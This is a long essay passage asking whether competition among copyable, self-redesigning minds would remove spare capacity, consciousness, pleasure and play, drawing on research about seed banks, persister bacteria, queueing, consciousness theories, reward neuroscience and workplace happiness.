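The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* explains that some desert plants live for less than a year and leave some of their seeds dormant in the ground even when conditions are good. If a drought kills every seedling, the dormant seeds can still sprout in a later year. In *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019) used 30 years of records on ten species to calculate what fraction of seeds would have to sprout each year for no rival strategy to do better. The predicted fractions explained 69% of the variation in the fractions that sprouted. Species whose dormant seeds survived better kept more of their seeds dormant.

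The real plants mostly held back more seeds than the model recommended. An optimizer that trusted the model would have reduced the reserve. This might have been right, but 30 years of records have a 74% chance of missing a once-a-century drought. The best fraction of seeds to hold back also changes with rainfall, according to a newer paper by several of the same researchers, described in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025).

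Bacteria keep a reserve of *persister cells*, which hardly grow and can survive antibiotics that kill their genetically identical neighbors. Joseph Bigger discovered them in 1944, when penicillin failed to kill all the cells in his *Staphylococcus* cultures. The reserve is usually small. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues, 2022) gives a range from one cell in 100 million to one in 100 for natural populations. In *Quantitative analysis of persister fractions suggests different mechanisms of formation*, Hofsteenge, van Nimwegen and Silander (2013) treated 12 strains of *E. coli* with ampicillin and found fractions from less than one in 100,000 to more than one in 10, though they had deliberately picked strains that differed a lot.

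When catastrophes are frequent, the reserve grows quickly. Van den Bergh, Michiels and colleagues exposed bacteria to antibiotics on a schedule similar to a patient's daily dose (*Frequency of antibiotic application drives rapid evolutionary adaptation of Escherichia coli persistence*, 2016). Single mutations raised the share of surviving cells to between 20% and 100%. Without antibiotics, the share fell slowly and only partly.

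Mathé-Hubert and colleagues studied a much longer period without antibiotics, using the twelve populations of *E. coli* that researchers have fed on sugar since 1988. After 50,000 generations, eleven had kept roughly their original level of persisters. In the twelfth, clearly fewer cells from the lineage that lives partly on acetate survived one of the two drugs tested, so a smaller reserve was possible.

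The reserve may have lasted because it slows growth so little. Growth falls in proportion to the fraction of persisters, so if one cell in 100,000 is dormant, a type with no reserve would need about 1.3 million generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The daily period of starvation in the flasks may also keep persisters useful. An agent that could inspect its own design would not have to wait for selection to shrink its reserve. If it calculated that the reserve was five times the size it needed, it could cut four-fifths of it at once.

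### Spare time and queues

Spare time makes an agent quicker to respond. Suppose a decorator needs an hour on average to ice a cake, orders arrive at random, and some cakes take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from order to finished cake is

working time / (1 − load)

where the load is the fraction of time the decorator is busy. A cake takes 2 hours at 50% load, 5 hours at 80%, 10 hours at 90% and 100 hours at 99%. The delays grow so fast because a busy decorator has little spare time in which to clear a backlog, and more orders keep arriving. A decorator who is idle for a fifth of the day finishes each order 20 times sooner than one who is idle for a hundredth of it.

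An impatient customer will pay for that speed, so this slack can survive harsh competition. But a large workforce needs proportionally much less of it, because busy moments for some workers coincide with quiet moments for others. If 100 decorators share one queue and have 10% spare capacity, only about one order in five has to wait at all, and the average wait is a little over a minute. To keep waits that rare, 10,000 decorators need about 1% spare capacity and a million need about 0.1%.

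Hanson's employers could do better still by starting a copy when an order arrives and ending it when the cake is finished. They would need spare hardware but no idle workers, and they could run less urgent, interruptible jobs on that hardware in the meantime. Sharing a queue helps less when all the orders rise together, as they might before a holiday, so some spare capacity would remain even in a very efficient economy.

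### Room to experiment

Firms may also need slack to discover anything new. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and argued that innovation should rise with slack up to a point and then fall. More slack lets people try more things, but it also weakens discipline over the projects they start.

*The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Terry Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) repeated the test using company data instead of surveys, for American firms listed on the stock market between 1993 and 2011. It found a similar relationship between spare money and research spending, even during downturns. But firms can spend more on research without innovating more, and successful innovation may be what gives firms spare money. Other studies have found that slack helps, hurts, or has no direct effect.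 It would be rash to use these studies to set the right amount of slack for an ordinary company, let alone for a population of copied minds.

The famous success stories are weaker evidence. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google later adopted a 20% rule. Pinsonneault, Austin and Rahrovani (2020), in *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, think such schemes can produce extraordinary results, but only if the kind of slack suits the kind of employee. Alexander also points to the inventions of monopolies such as Xerox, which had money to spare. A commenter replied that a monopoly gets the credit for every invention in its field because nobody else works there. One company with ten inventions a year looks more impressive than ten companies with two each, although the ten together invent twice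 as much.

Persister cells provide better evidence that slack protects unfinished improvements. *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* combines a model with experimental data on *E. coli*. When many cells could persist, mutations that gave a little resistance had time to establish themselves, because the antibiotic killed fewer of the cells that carried them. When few cells could persist, selection was harsher, and rare mutations with large effects spread rapidly but unpredictably. Slack therefore favored gradual improvement, as in Alexander's story of the eye.

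Exploration also resembles something people enjoy more than other useful kinds of slack do, since play is one way of exploring. But an agent could explore by testing 10,000 bread recipes in order and recording the results, and it might not enjoy any of the work.

### What the reserve would consist of

These arguments all support keeping something spare, but none of them shows that anybody will enjoy it. A bakery might keep flour, cash or a second oven in reserve. A rose garden would help it through a flour shortage only if it could sell the land.

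Research on bacteria also suggests that the reserve that slows growth least may leave everyone else working at full capacity. A population can prepare for disaster by having every cell divert some of its protein from growth to protection, or by letting a few cells go dormant. Berkvens and colleagues show that the population with dormant cells grows faster as long as the dormant share of cells is smaller than the share of protein that each cell would otherwise divert. They expect this to be true nearly always when disasters are rare. In an economy of emulations, the equivalent would be to keep a few copies in storage while the rest worked without holidays.

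The case is better for reserves that consist of people's time. Firefighters have to be at the station between fires, and they cost their town the same whether or not they play cards. Competition therefore gives the town no reason to end their card games, as long as they stop when the alarm rings. This works because a town cannot switch its firefighters off. An employer could pause an emulated firefighter until the alarm rang, which would save the rent on its hardware, or have it process insurance claims in the meantime. Letting it play cards would then cost money, and an employer bent on winning would not allow it.

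Spare capacity that helps an agent compete protects enjoyment mainly when the agent can enjoy the same hours it holds in reserve, and copying and pausing would make such hours rarer. The calculation that justifies a reserve also limits its size, so an agent that knew its ideal reserve was 1% of its capacity would have no competitive reason to keep 2%.

### When nobody can tell which slack is idle

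The best reply is that nobody will know the ideal reserve. The formulas require an agent to list the possible disasters and estimate their probabilities. Under *deep uncertainty* it can do neither, and spare capacity that looks idle may protect against a disaster nobody has thought of.

Dormant bacteria called persister cells are a good example. They existed long before people used antibiotics, probably because dormancy helped bacteria survive starvation and other natural stresses. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen that penicillin would threaten *Staphylococcus*. A designer who removed dormancy from a well-fed culture would have made it grow slightly faster, but the first dose of penicillin might then have killed every cell.

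A single all-purpose reserve might not be enough either. Hofsteenge and colleagues found that the fraction of a strain's cells that persisted under one antibiotic did not reliably predict the fraction that persisted under another, even for two drugs that attack the same targets. An agent facing unknown dangers may therefore need many kinds of reserve without knowing which will matter.

This reply is much stronger for slack that barely slows growth than for slack that slows it a lot. Suppose a feature might prevent a disaster that would halve a business, lowering the logarithm of its size by ln 2, or about 0.69. A garden that slows growth by 1% a year is then worth keeping as insurance only if it prevents such a disaster at least once every 69 years or so (0.69/0.01). About 210 years of records without such a disaster would make that rate implausible at the usual 95% level. A flowerpot that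 slows growth by 0.01% a year has to prevent one only every 6,900 years, and it would take about 21,000 years of records to rule that out.

The owner might pay far more to prevent a disaster that would destroy the business completely. But an owner who can't estimate any of the probabilities can't tell whether the garden is more likely to save the bakery in an unforeseen crisis or to bankrupt it through its cost. Deep uncertainty gives the owner a reason to be careful with irreversible changes, but no particular reason to favor the rose garden.

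Records are also less useful in a fast-changing economy, where past conditions may never return. An agent would then have more reason to keep features whose purpose it did not understand, but it could store them without using them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding system that rewrites its own program, archived its earlier versions in case they proved useful later. An emulation could likewise archive a copy of itself before deleting its love of music from every working copy, and the love of music would then exist only in a copy that nobody was running.

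## Whether a capable agent needs consciousness

A copy that no longer loves music may still enjoy its work, but only if it can feel. Philosophers call the capacity to feel *phenomenal consciousness*. An agent has it if there is something it is like to be that agent, such as what a baker experiences when smelling bread. A thermostat responds to heat but presumably feels nothing. Bostrom feared a society of rented modules in which nobody is conscious. Whether competition would produce such a society depends on what consciousness does for those who have it.

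### Whistles and by-products

Consciousness might perform some function more efficiently than anything else could. Competition would then preserve it, even if no agent valued it. It might instead be an unavoidable byproduct of certain abilities, as heat is of running an engine, and any agent that needed those abilities would be conscious. Or it might be a dispensable feature of how brains happen to work. A redesign that replaced the brain's methods with better ones could then remove it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

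*Functions of Consciousness* (Seth, 2008) quotes the biologist Thomas Huxley, who compared animal consciousness to a steam locomotive's whistle, which has no influence on the machinery. But a whistle uses steam, so an engineer who wanted to save coal might remove it. Under the earlier assumptions about testing, an agent with a billion copies would look for savings as small as 0.02%. If the processes behind experience used 0.1% of a mind's computing power, did nothing useful and could be switched off separately, an agent determined to win would switch them off. If they used no resources, competition would neither remove nor protect them.

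The fact that consciousness evolved suggests but doesn't prove that it is useful. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that people usually function worse when something disturbs their consciousness, which suggests that it does something. Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, an interview on the podcast ForeCast. He argues that if people's reports of their experiences are any guide to those experiences, consciousness must affect what people say.

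However, consciousness could have effects and still be replaceable. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* mentions the rival view that consciousness survived by chance or as a by-product of complex brains. Even if it evolved to do a particular job, a designer might find another way to do that job.

### What the main theories imply for a redesigned mind

According to *global workspace theory*, a mind consists of many specialized processes, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them. Broadcasting through a shared hub saves wiring, because 100 processes need 4,950 links to connect directly to one another but only 100 to connect to the hub. However, the hub can handle only a little information at a time.

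A computer may not need to limit its links in this way, so a designer might replace the hub with thousands of direct links between modules. If the theory is right, a mind could lose consciousness through a change that otherwise only made it faster. An agent that often meets new problems has more reason to keep the hub, because nobody can tell in advance which modules will need a given piece of information.

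On *higher-order theories*, consciousness depends on self-knowledge, so a person's anger is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being angry. This might make agents that redesign themselves likely to stay conscious, since they need to know a lot about their own states. But in *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008), a leading higher-order theorist, doubts that this kind of consciousness is useful. He argues that being awake and aware of one's surroundings is plainly useful, but that it is far less clear what anyone gains when their thoughts and desires are themselves conscious. A group of copies could also leave self-knowledge to a few designers, while a million workers ran the finished design without monitoring themselves.

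*Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its measure, phi, depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on what the system computes. Under the theory, two machines could therefore do identical work although only one felt anything. For example, a network with loops that runs for ten steps would give the same answers as a chain of ten copies of its parts, each passing its results to the next. The looped network would have some consciousness under the theory, but the chain would have none because nothing in it feeds back.

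Competition might favor the loops, but only because the chain needs ten times as many parts. Defenders of the theory also argue that ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness even while simulating a whole brain. If they are right, emulations on such computers would feel little or nothing from the start, and the consciousness of later minds would depend on which hardware was cheapest.

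Other theories tie consciousness to biology. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* lists several candidate brain processes, such as signals that return from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has suggested that consciousness may depend on having a living body that must regulate itself to survive. If so, a brain copied into a computer would be unconscious even before anyone redesigned it. Competition could still reduce the amount of consciousness in the world by replacing living people with unconscious emulations.

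*Illusionists* believe that phenomenal consciousness, as most people understand it, doesn't exist and only seems to because of how our brains work. If they are right, competition can't destroy it, but could still destroy whatever we cared about under that name. On a closely related view, Carlsmith says, asking whether a mind is conscious is like asking whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. Once we know that the pattern copies itself but has no metabolism, there is no further fact to learn about whether it is alive. Similarly, a redesigned mind might have some of the features we associate with consciousness and lack others, with no deeper fact about whether it was "really" conscious.

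Carlsmith takes this view seriously but finds it very hard to believe of himself. He adds that such a question can still matter a lot. If you care about whatever is conscious, you have to decide what counts as conscious before you know what to protect.

### What people can do without seeing

The best-known evidence that complex behavior doesn't require experience comes from *blindsight*. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet respond correctly to things there. Surgery on the visual cortex can produce a similar condition in monkeys. Fitch and colleagues describe Nicholas Humphrey's study of one such monkey, Helen, who could still use vision to guide a good deal of her behavior, though she apparently remained unaware of much of what she saw.

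Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, treats blindsight as a model of how most animal species think. He believes that they share information widely within their brains but feel nothing, and that only birds and mammals have phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, fish and insects have competed successfully for hundreds of millions of years without it. He does think it helps the animals that have it, because feeling makes events matter to an individual who might otherwise ignore them. (Whether an agent needs pleasure and pain for this is a separate question.)

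Blindsight is a poor substitute for ordinary sight. Patients usually have to be asked to guess, and they seldom use what they detect unprompted. A thirsty patient would probably not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. This might mean people need conscious experience to act spontaneously on what they see, but the brain injury also destroyed much of their ordinary visual processing, which could explain the difference equally well.

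The philosopher Ned Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who could prompt these guesses at will, so that knowledge of the glass came to mind without any visual experience. Block did not claim that such people exist. An engineer could build something similar by sending a visual module's output directly to a planning module, but this would not show whether the system had any experience.

People with healthy eyes also respond to things they don't notice. A word shown too briefly to notice can speed up their reaction to a related word, but such effects are usually small and brief. According to *What is consciousness and what it is for*, researchers associate consciousness with complex tasks, particularly ones that are new or require flexibility. The ability to handle such tasks would be useful to almost any competitor. But experimenters often hide an image by showing it very briefly or making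 it faint, which also gives the brain less information.

Experiments on unseen images mostly show the benefits of *access consciousness*, which information has when a person can use it widely, for example to reason, act or report. They also don't show what feeling adds to this wide access, and many theories about what consciousness is for leave feeling out.

### The test of two theories

If scientists knew which brain processes produce experience, they could ask whether a redesigned mind would need them. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) directly compared two theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

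The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object, so at any time only some kinds of image mattered to the task. This helped separate brain activity due to seeing an image from activity due to acting on it. The researchers scanned 120 people with magnetic resonance imaging, measured magnetic fields outside the head in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

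| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | The front of the brain must have it | The back has the most | Both had the image's category, but the direction a face was turned was clear only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on? | The front responds briefly when it appears and again when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, but none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of responses |
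| Which areas become synchronized? | The front and areas that recognize categories, briefly | Areas within the back, for as long as the image lasts | The measure chosen in advance supported neither prediction |

A computer program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% using those at the front (guessing would give 50%). An additional analysis found brief links between the front and areas that recognize faces and objects, as workspace theory predicts. The evidence against lasting links at the back is weaker than it seems, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers needed to look.

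Ferrante and colleagues did not conclude that either theory had won. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for further tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice.

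We can infer little about redesigned minds from the results. The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when activity would occur in a human brain. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a theorist could give up those predictions and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core, the part that would apply to a machine. The participants could also see every image clearly, so the experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious processing and couldn't show what consciousness is good for.

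This uncertainty is a problem even for an agent that wants to stay conscious. It could preserve the processes that produce experience and redesign the rest, but only if it knew which processes those were.

### Carlsmith on competition and self-modeling

Carlsmith compares extreme competition to an employer who cuts vacations to the minimum that keeps workers productive, then finds workers who need no vacation. Consciousness might disappear in the same way if unconscious minds could do the work.

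Carlsmith also suggests that it might not, because consciousness may be closely tied to having a detailed model of oneself in one's surroundings and keeping track of one's own internal states. He expects capable AI systems to develop such models because they are useful. Even power-maximizers would have to be extremely intelligent to build good spaceships. If any agent that models itself is conscious, a world of power-maximizers would be full of conscious beings, though they might not be happy.

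How reassuring this is depends on how detailed the model has to be. An ordinary computer keeps track of its memory and temperature, and few people think this makes it conscious. If experience requires something much richer, such as a sense of one's own past and future, many useful workers might not need it. A company could have one planner with a rich model of itself for every million workers with almost none. Competition would then preserve consciousness in the planners but remove it from nearly all the minds that do the work.

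Carlsmith is unsure whether a capable agent needs consciousness. He imagines someone who doesn't understand flight building a machine that looks like a bird and flaps its wings. The machine probably won't fly. Similarly, a machine that resembles a conscious being may not be conscious. He thinks the comparison is a little too pessimistic, because AI systems have to solve many of the problems that brains evolved to solve. But consciousness may be only one of several solutions to those problems, or a side effect of the one that brains use.

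### Feathers and flight

Fitch and colleagues also use flight as a comparison, and their example shows why the usefulness of consciousness in brains is weak evidence that other designs need it. A bird's flight feathers are light, springy and asymmetrical, which suits them well to flying, but feathers evolved before powered flight, and bats and aircraft fly without them. Someone who had seen only birds might reasonably conclude that feathers were essential. We may be in a similar position with consciousness, because human minds are the only ones we know from the inside.

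Computer science adds to the doubt that a capable agent needs consciousness. In *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, Bryson discusses how hard it is to find a use for consciousness given what computers can already do. Scientists have proposed that it helps animals combine information from several senses, direct attention, and work out which of their decisions led to a good result. Programmers can build systems that do each of these things and can describe how they work without mentioning experience.

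One reply is that a programmer could create experience without mentioning it or knowing about it, just as an engineer who builds a fast engine also produces heat, even if heat isn't in the plans. AI systems already do a lot of work that people do consciously. This shows that the work doesn't require consciousness only if the systems are unconscious, and no one can yet tell whether they are. If they are conscious, consciousness may come with the ability to do the work.

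The answer may also depend on the kind of consciousness. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) distinguishes three kinds in humans and argues that each may have evolved differently and have its own function. A redesign might therefore keep an agent's ability to reflect on itself but remove its sensations, or the reverse.

### Replacing neurons and redesigning minds

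The best-known argument that a machine could keep human experience is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same detailed *functional organization* have the same experiences. Functional organization is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another and produce its behavior, whatever those parts are made of.

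In a thought experiment by Chalmers, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbors exactly as the old neuron did. Your behavior never changes. If the all-silicon version feels nothing, your experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended all your experience, which seems arbitrary. If it faded, then at some stage you would watch a basketball game and sincerely describe bright red uniforms while experiencing only a dull pink. You would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything you feel. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would not fade.

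A second version concerns the kind of experience. Suppose the silicon system sees blue where you see red. If surgeons replace your brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage must change the experience by enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue. Suppose you then have both the original and the silicon version of the part replaced at that stage, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the colors you see, but you would never notice or mention it, because both parts affect the rest of your brain in the same way. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than fading.

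Neither argument is a proof, and supporters of integrated information theory would reject the conclusion. Surgeons may also be unable to replace neurons in this way. Carlsmith points out that the rest of the brain may depend on so many properties of each component that no other material could take its place. This would not refute Chalmers's principle, which applies only to systems that share the same organization. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organization that consciousness requires.

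If the principle is true and a computer can reproduce the brain's organization in enough detail, a faithful emulation would be conscious. But the principle doesn't imply that the emulation would stay conscious if it were redesigned, because redesign changes the organization. Chalmers notes that experience often fades when functioning changes, as it does when a person falls asleep. This isn't strange, because a drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake. An emulation that replaced its abilities one by one could also lose its experience, and it might lose the ability to notice the loss.

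The argument might not cover a redesign even if it left behavior exactly the same. Suppose an emulated baker uses a long series of mental steps to work out how much flour to use, and an engineer replaces those steps with a table of stored answers. The baker gives the same answers with less computation, but the parts of its mind no longer affect one another in the same way. Competitors would be eager to make this kind of change because customers would see no difference. If the engineer also kept the parts that produce the baker's remarks about the smell of bread, those remarks would no longer be good evidence that the baker smelled anything.

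The argument is more useful to an agent that wants to stay conscious. Such an agent could keep a core with the same organization as its original mind and add new abilities around it. If the core used a fixed amount of hardware, it would take up a smaller share of the agent's resources as the rest of the agent grew, but it might also have less and less influence over what the agent did.

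## Whether a capable agent needs pleasure and play

An agent could stay conscious and enjoy nothing. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks how the most productive emulated workers would feel. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine ourselves in their place, because their owners could set their mood directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. If the owners cared only about profit, they would make the workers feel whatever made them most productive.

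### The mood an employer would choose

There are some grounds for optimism. In worldwide surveys, most people call themselves at least quite happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people in so many times and places, it might help emulations too. Bostrom says their economy could be "quite paradisiacal" if joyful eagerness is the best state for most jobs.

But happiness may have been useful for reasons that no longer apply. Cheerful people seem healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which makes them more popular. If cheerfulness evolved partly to signal these qualities, people may be happier than their work requires, and an employer who could inspect a worker's mind would not need the signal. Happy workers might also be prone to creative ideas that most employers don't want, while anxious workers might get on with the job and make fewer mistakes.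 Bostrom claims only that nobody knows this to be false. If it is true, the workers might wish they had never been born, so he would want someone to have the power to intervene.

He also suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear, because a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit utility function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) than with rewards it can feel.

### Learning, wanting and liking

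Whether something else could replace pleasure depends on what pleasure does. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, divides reward into learning, wanting and liking.

Learning needs a signal that compares results with expectations. A simple version is

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

where *α* sets how fast the learner adjusts. If a baker expects a new loaf to sell 40 a day, it sells 60, and *α* is 0.1, the estimate rises to 42. A spreadsheet can do this, and presumably enjoys none of it.

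Wanting and liking are harder to separate, because people mostly want what they like. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that how much a rat eats is a poor measure of its pleasure, because a rat that doesn't want food won't approach it. Researchers therefore squirt a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips or stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

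*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the brain regions most involved in seeking rewards. These rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue anything else, but their faces still showed normal liking for sugar, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue food more eagerly but did not make them like it more.

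People can also want something without enjoying it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

This adds a third possibility to Bostrom's choice between joyful and anxious workers. An employer might increase an emulation's wanting without changing its liking, producing a bookkeeper who is desperate to balance the accounts but takes no pleasure in it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that such a worker would be less productive.

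Liking might get some protection from its position in the brain. It depends on small "hotspots" within the larger circuits for wanting, so crude attempts to remove one might damage the other. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found a new one at the base of the forebrain. Each of three drugs injected there increased rats' liking for sugar, while none did so in a neighboring area, where one drug slightly reduced it. A designer with such a map could be more precise. (Facial reactions don't prove that a rat feels anything, which is a separate question.)

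### One scale for many needs

Pleasure may also help an agent choose between needs that have no common unit. A baker may be hungry, tired and in pain from a burnt hand while the last batch of dough is ready for the oven. Some psychologists think that the brain compares these demands on a single scale from displeasure to pleasure. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* describes a related theory in which pain weakens when something else matters more, as when an athlete plays on with an injury. Rewards have reduced pain in experiments on animals and people.

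An agent with several needs and one body must have some way to compare those needs, but numbers are enough for this. *Hedonic quality or reward?* describes a robot with a "pleasure" signal that changes how strongly the robot perceives the things it needs, and so influences which of them it pursues. The signal performs part of the function of pleasure whether or not the robot feels anything.

If humans use a common scale, pleasure might be easy to redirect. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on" view, in which the same brain circuits make music, drink and sport enjoyable, with the view that each pleasure has its own mechanism. According to the paper, research so far suggests that the mechanisms are similar. A designer might then be able to make an agent enjoy processing invoices instead of music, so that it still felt enjoyment but no longer loved music.

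### Motivation without pain

The philosopher David Pearce proposes keeping the differences in how good experiences feel while making all of them pleasant. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate suffering, and that "gradients of bliss" will motivate our descendants. They would avoid touching a hot oven because it would feel less wonderful than leaving it alone.

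This is different from constant bliss, as a small example shows.

| Option | Ordinary scale | Pearce's scale | Constant bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the hot oven | −6 | 14 | 23 |
| Stand still | 0 | 20 | 23 |
| Take out the bread | 3 | 23 | 23 |

Pearce's scale adds 20 to every score, so an agent that picks the highest score makes the same choice as before. The same is true under uncertainty, because every average also rises by 20. Under constant bliss, however, the agent has no reason to prefer one option over another. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but they lack pain's warning as well as its unpleasantness, and Pearce wants to remove only the unpleasantness.

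If raising an agent's whole scale of pleasure and pain took no extra resources and changed none of its choices, competition would not select for or against it. Agents that could redesign themselves could then be as happy as they liked without becoming less competitive. This possibility is one of the better reasons to hope that self-redesign would let agents keep what they value.

However, raising the scale can change choices that affect how long an experience lasts. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper will be deleted when it finishes a task. It can work hard for 10 minutes at −2 a minute or take it easy for 20 minutes at −1.5. If it wants the highest total, it will work hard, because −20 is better than −30. Adding 20 to every minute changes the totals to 180 and 370, so it will take it easy. An employer could solve this by attaching the extra pleasure to finishing the task instead. If finishing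 is worth 200, the totals are 180 for working hard and 170 for taking it easy. But an employer who didn't care about suffering might find it simpler to leave the bookkeeper miserable.

Pearce wrote in 1995 that dopamine-driven euphoria can make people more motivated, and he treated the dopamine system as the core of the brain's pleasure circuitry. But Robinson and Berridge's evidence suggests that more dopamine might only make people want things more, without making them like those things more. If so, engineers would have to work on liking itself to produce gradients of bliss.

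### Whether happy workers produce more

Experiments on ordinary people suggest that being happier can make them more productive. Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, cheered up randomly chosen participants, for example with a comedy clip, and paid everyone according to how many sums they got right. In three kinds of experiment, the happier participants were about 12% more productive. A fourth study found that people who had recently dealt with a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive. The participants only did short arithmetic tasks in a laboratory, however, so the results may not apply to work over a whole career.

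Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, studied 1,793 sales workers at 11 British call centers over six months. Each week the workers clicked on one of five faces to report how happy they had been. Making sales might cheer workers up, so the researchers looked for something that affected sales only by changing mood. They used gloomy weather, which should affect mood more in a glass tower than in a building with few windows. Calls came from all over the country, so local weather was unlikely to affect what the callers wanted.

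A one-standard-deviation increase in visible gloom lowered happiness by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and sales by about 2.5%. Dividing the change in sales by the change in happiness gives roughly 12% more sales for each point of happiness. Happier workers took slightly more calls an hour, but most of the gain came from turning more calls into sales.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6 extra sales a week, or about 3% to 24% of the average of 25. A simple comparison of each worker's happier and unhappier weeks gives only about 1.4% per point. Bellet and colleagues think this comparison understates the effect, but the higher estimate is too high if gloomy weather reduces sales in glass buildings other than by lowering mood. Adjacent faces are 2.5 points apart on the converted scale, so moving up one face would raise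 sales by a third or more, which seems like a lot. The World Database of Happiness lists a 63% non-response rate for the survey. In a 2020 version of the paper, the most common answer was the unhappiest face, so the results may be better evidence about relieving misery than about producing joy.

According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), the effect was near zero for routine orders but close to 20% per point for complicated sales such as renegotiating a contract. It was also stronger in weeks when customers were less satisfied. Bellet and colleagues suggest that unhappy workers find it hard to fake the friendliness that such calls require. If they are right, a worker redesigned to fake friendliness perfectly would not need to be happy to do well on these calls.

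Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, found the opposite effect at nine American call centers. They used rain and local sports teams' results as sources of good and bad moods. For each step up a five-step mood scale, workers took 0.9 to 1.3 fewer calls an hour, from an average of 7.1, mainly because they spent more time unavailable for calls.

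Pay may explain much of the difference. Most of the American workers earned a fixed wage, and the harm was smaller for those whose pay depended on performance. Coviello and colleagues note that 70% of the British workers received a large performance bonus. The studies also measured different outcomes, calls and sales, and a worker who takes fewer calls can sell more on each.

Together the studies suggest that an employer would choose different moods for different jobs. Happiness might help an emulation calm an angry customer but do nothing for one that processes orders. But the studies looked at small mood changes in unmodified people. Removing a happy worker's temptation to take longer breaks might make that worker more productive, or it might make happiness unnecessary.

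### What young animals learn from play

Play is a stronger candidate for behavior that looks idle but is useful. Young rats spend a lot of time play-fighting. Rats kept alone during the weeks when play is most common have trouble with other rats as adults. For example, they are slow to submit to a larger male on his own territory, so they tend to provoke further attacks.

Isolation deprives a rat of company as well as play. In the 1970s, Dorothy Einon and colleagues gave isolated young rats an hour a day with a partner to separate the two effects. Playful partners prevented much of the harm from isolation, but partners drugged so that they couldn't play did not.

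In 2001 the biologists Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed that play trains animals for the unexpected. Animals at play often put themselves at a disadvantage. A rat that has pinned its partner may loosen its grip and let itself be thrown off balance. On this theory, the rat is practicing how to recover from a stumble or a shock without panicking. That would explain why play looks so inefficient. But the theory is hard to test, because researchers can't easily remove the surprises and leave the rest of play intact.

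Minds that can be copied may not need play, even if kittens do. A commenter on an essay about curiosity by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares pointed out that a kitten has to play because nobody can put an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained mind and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes.

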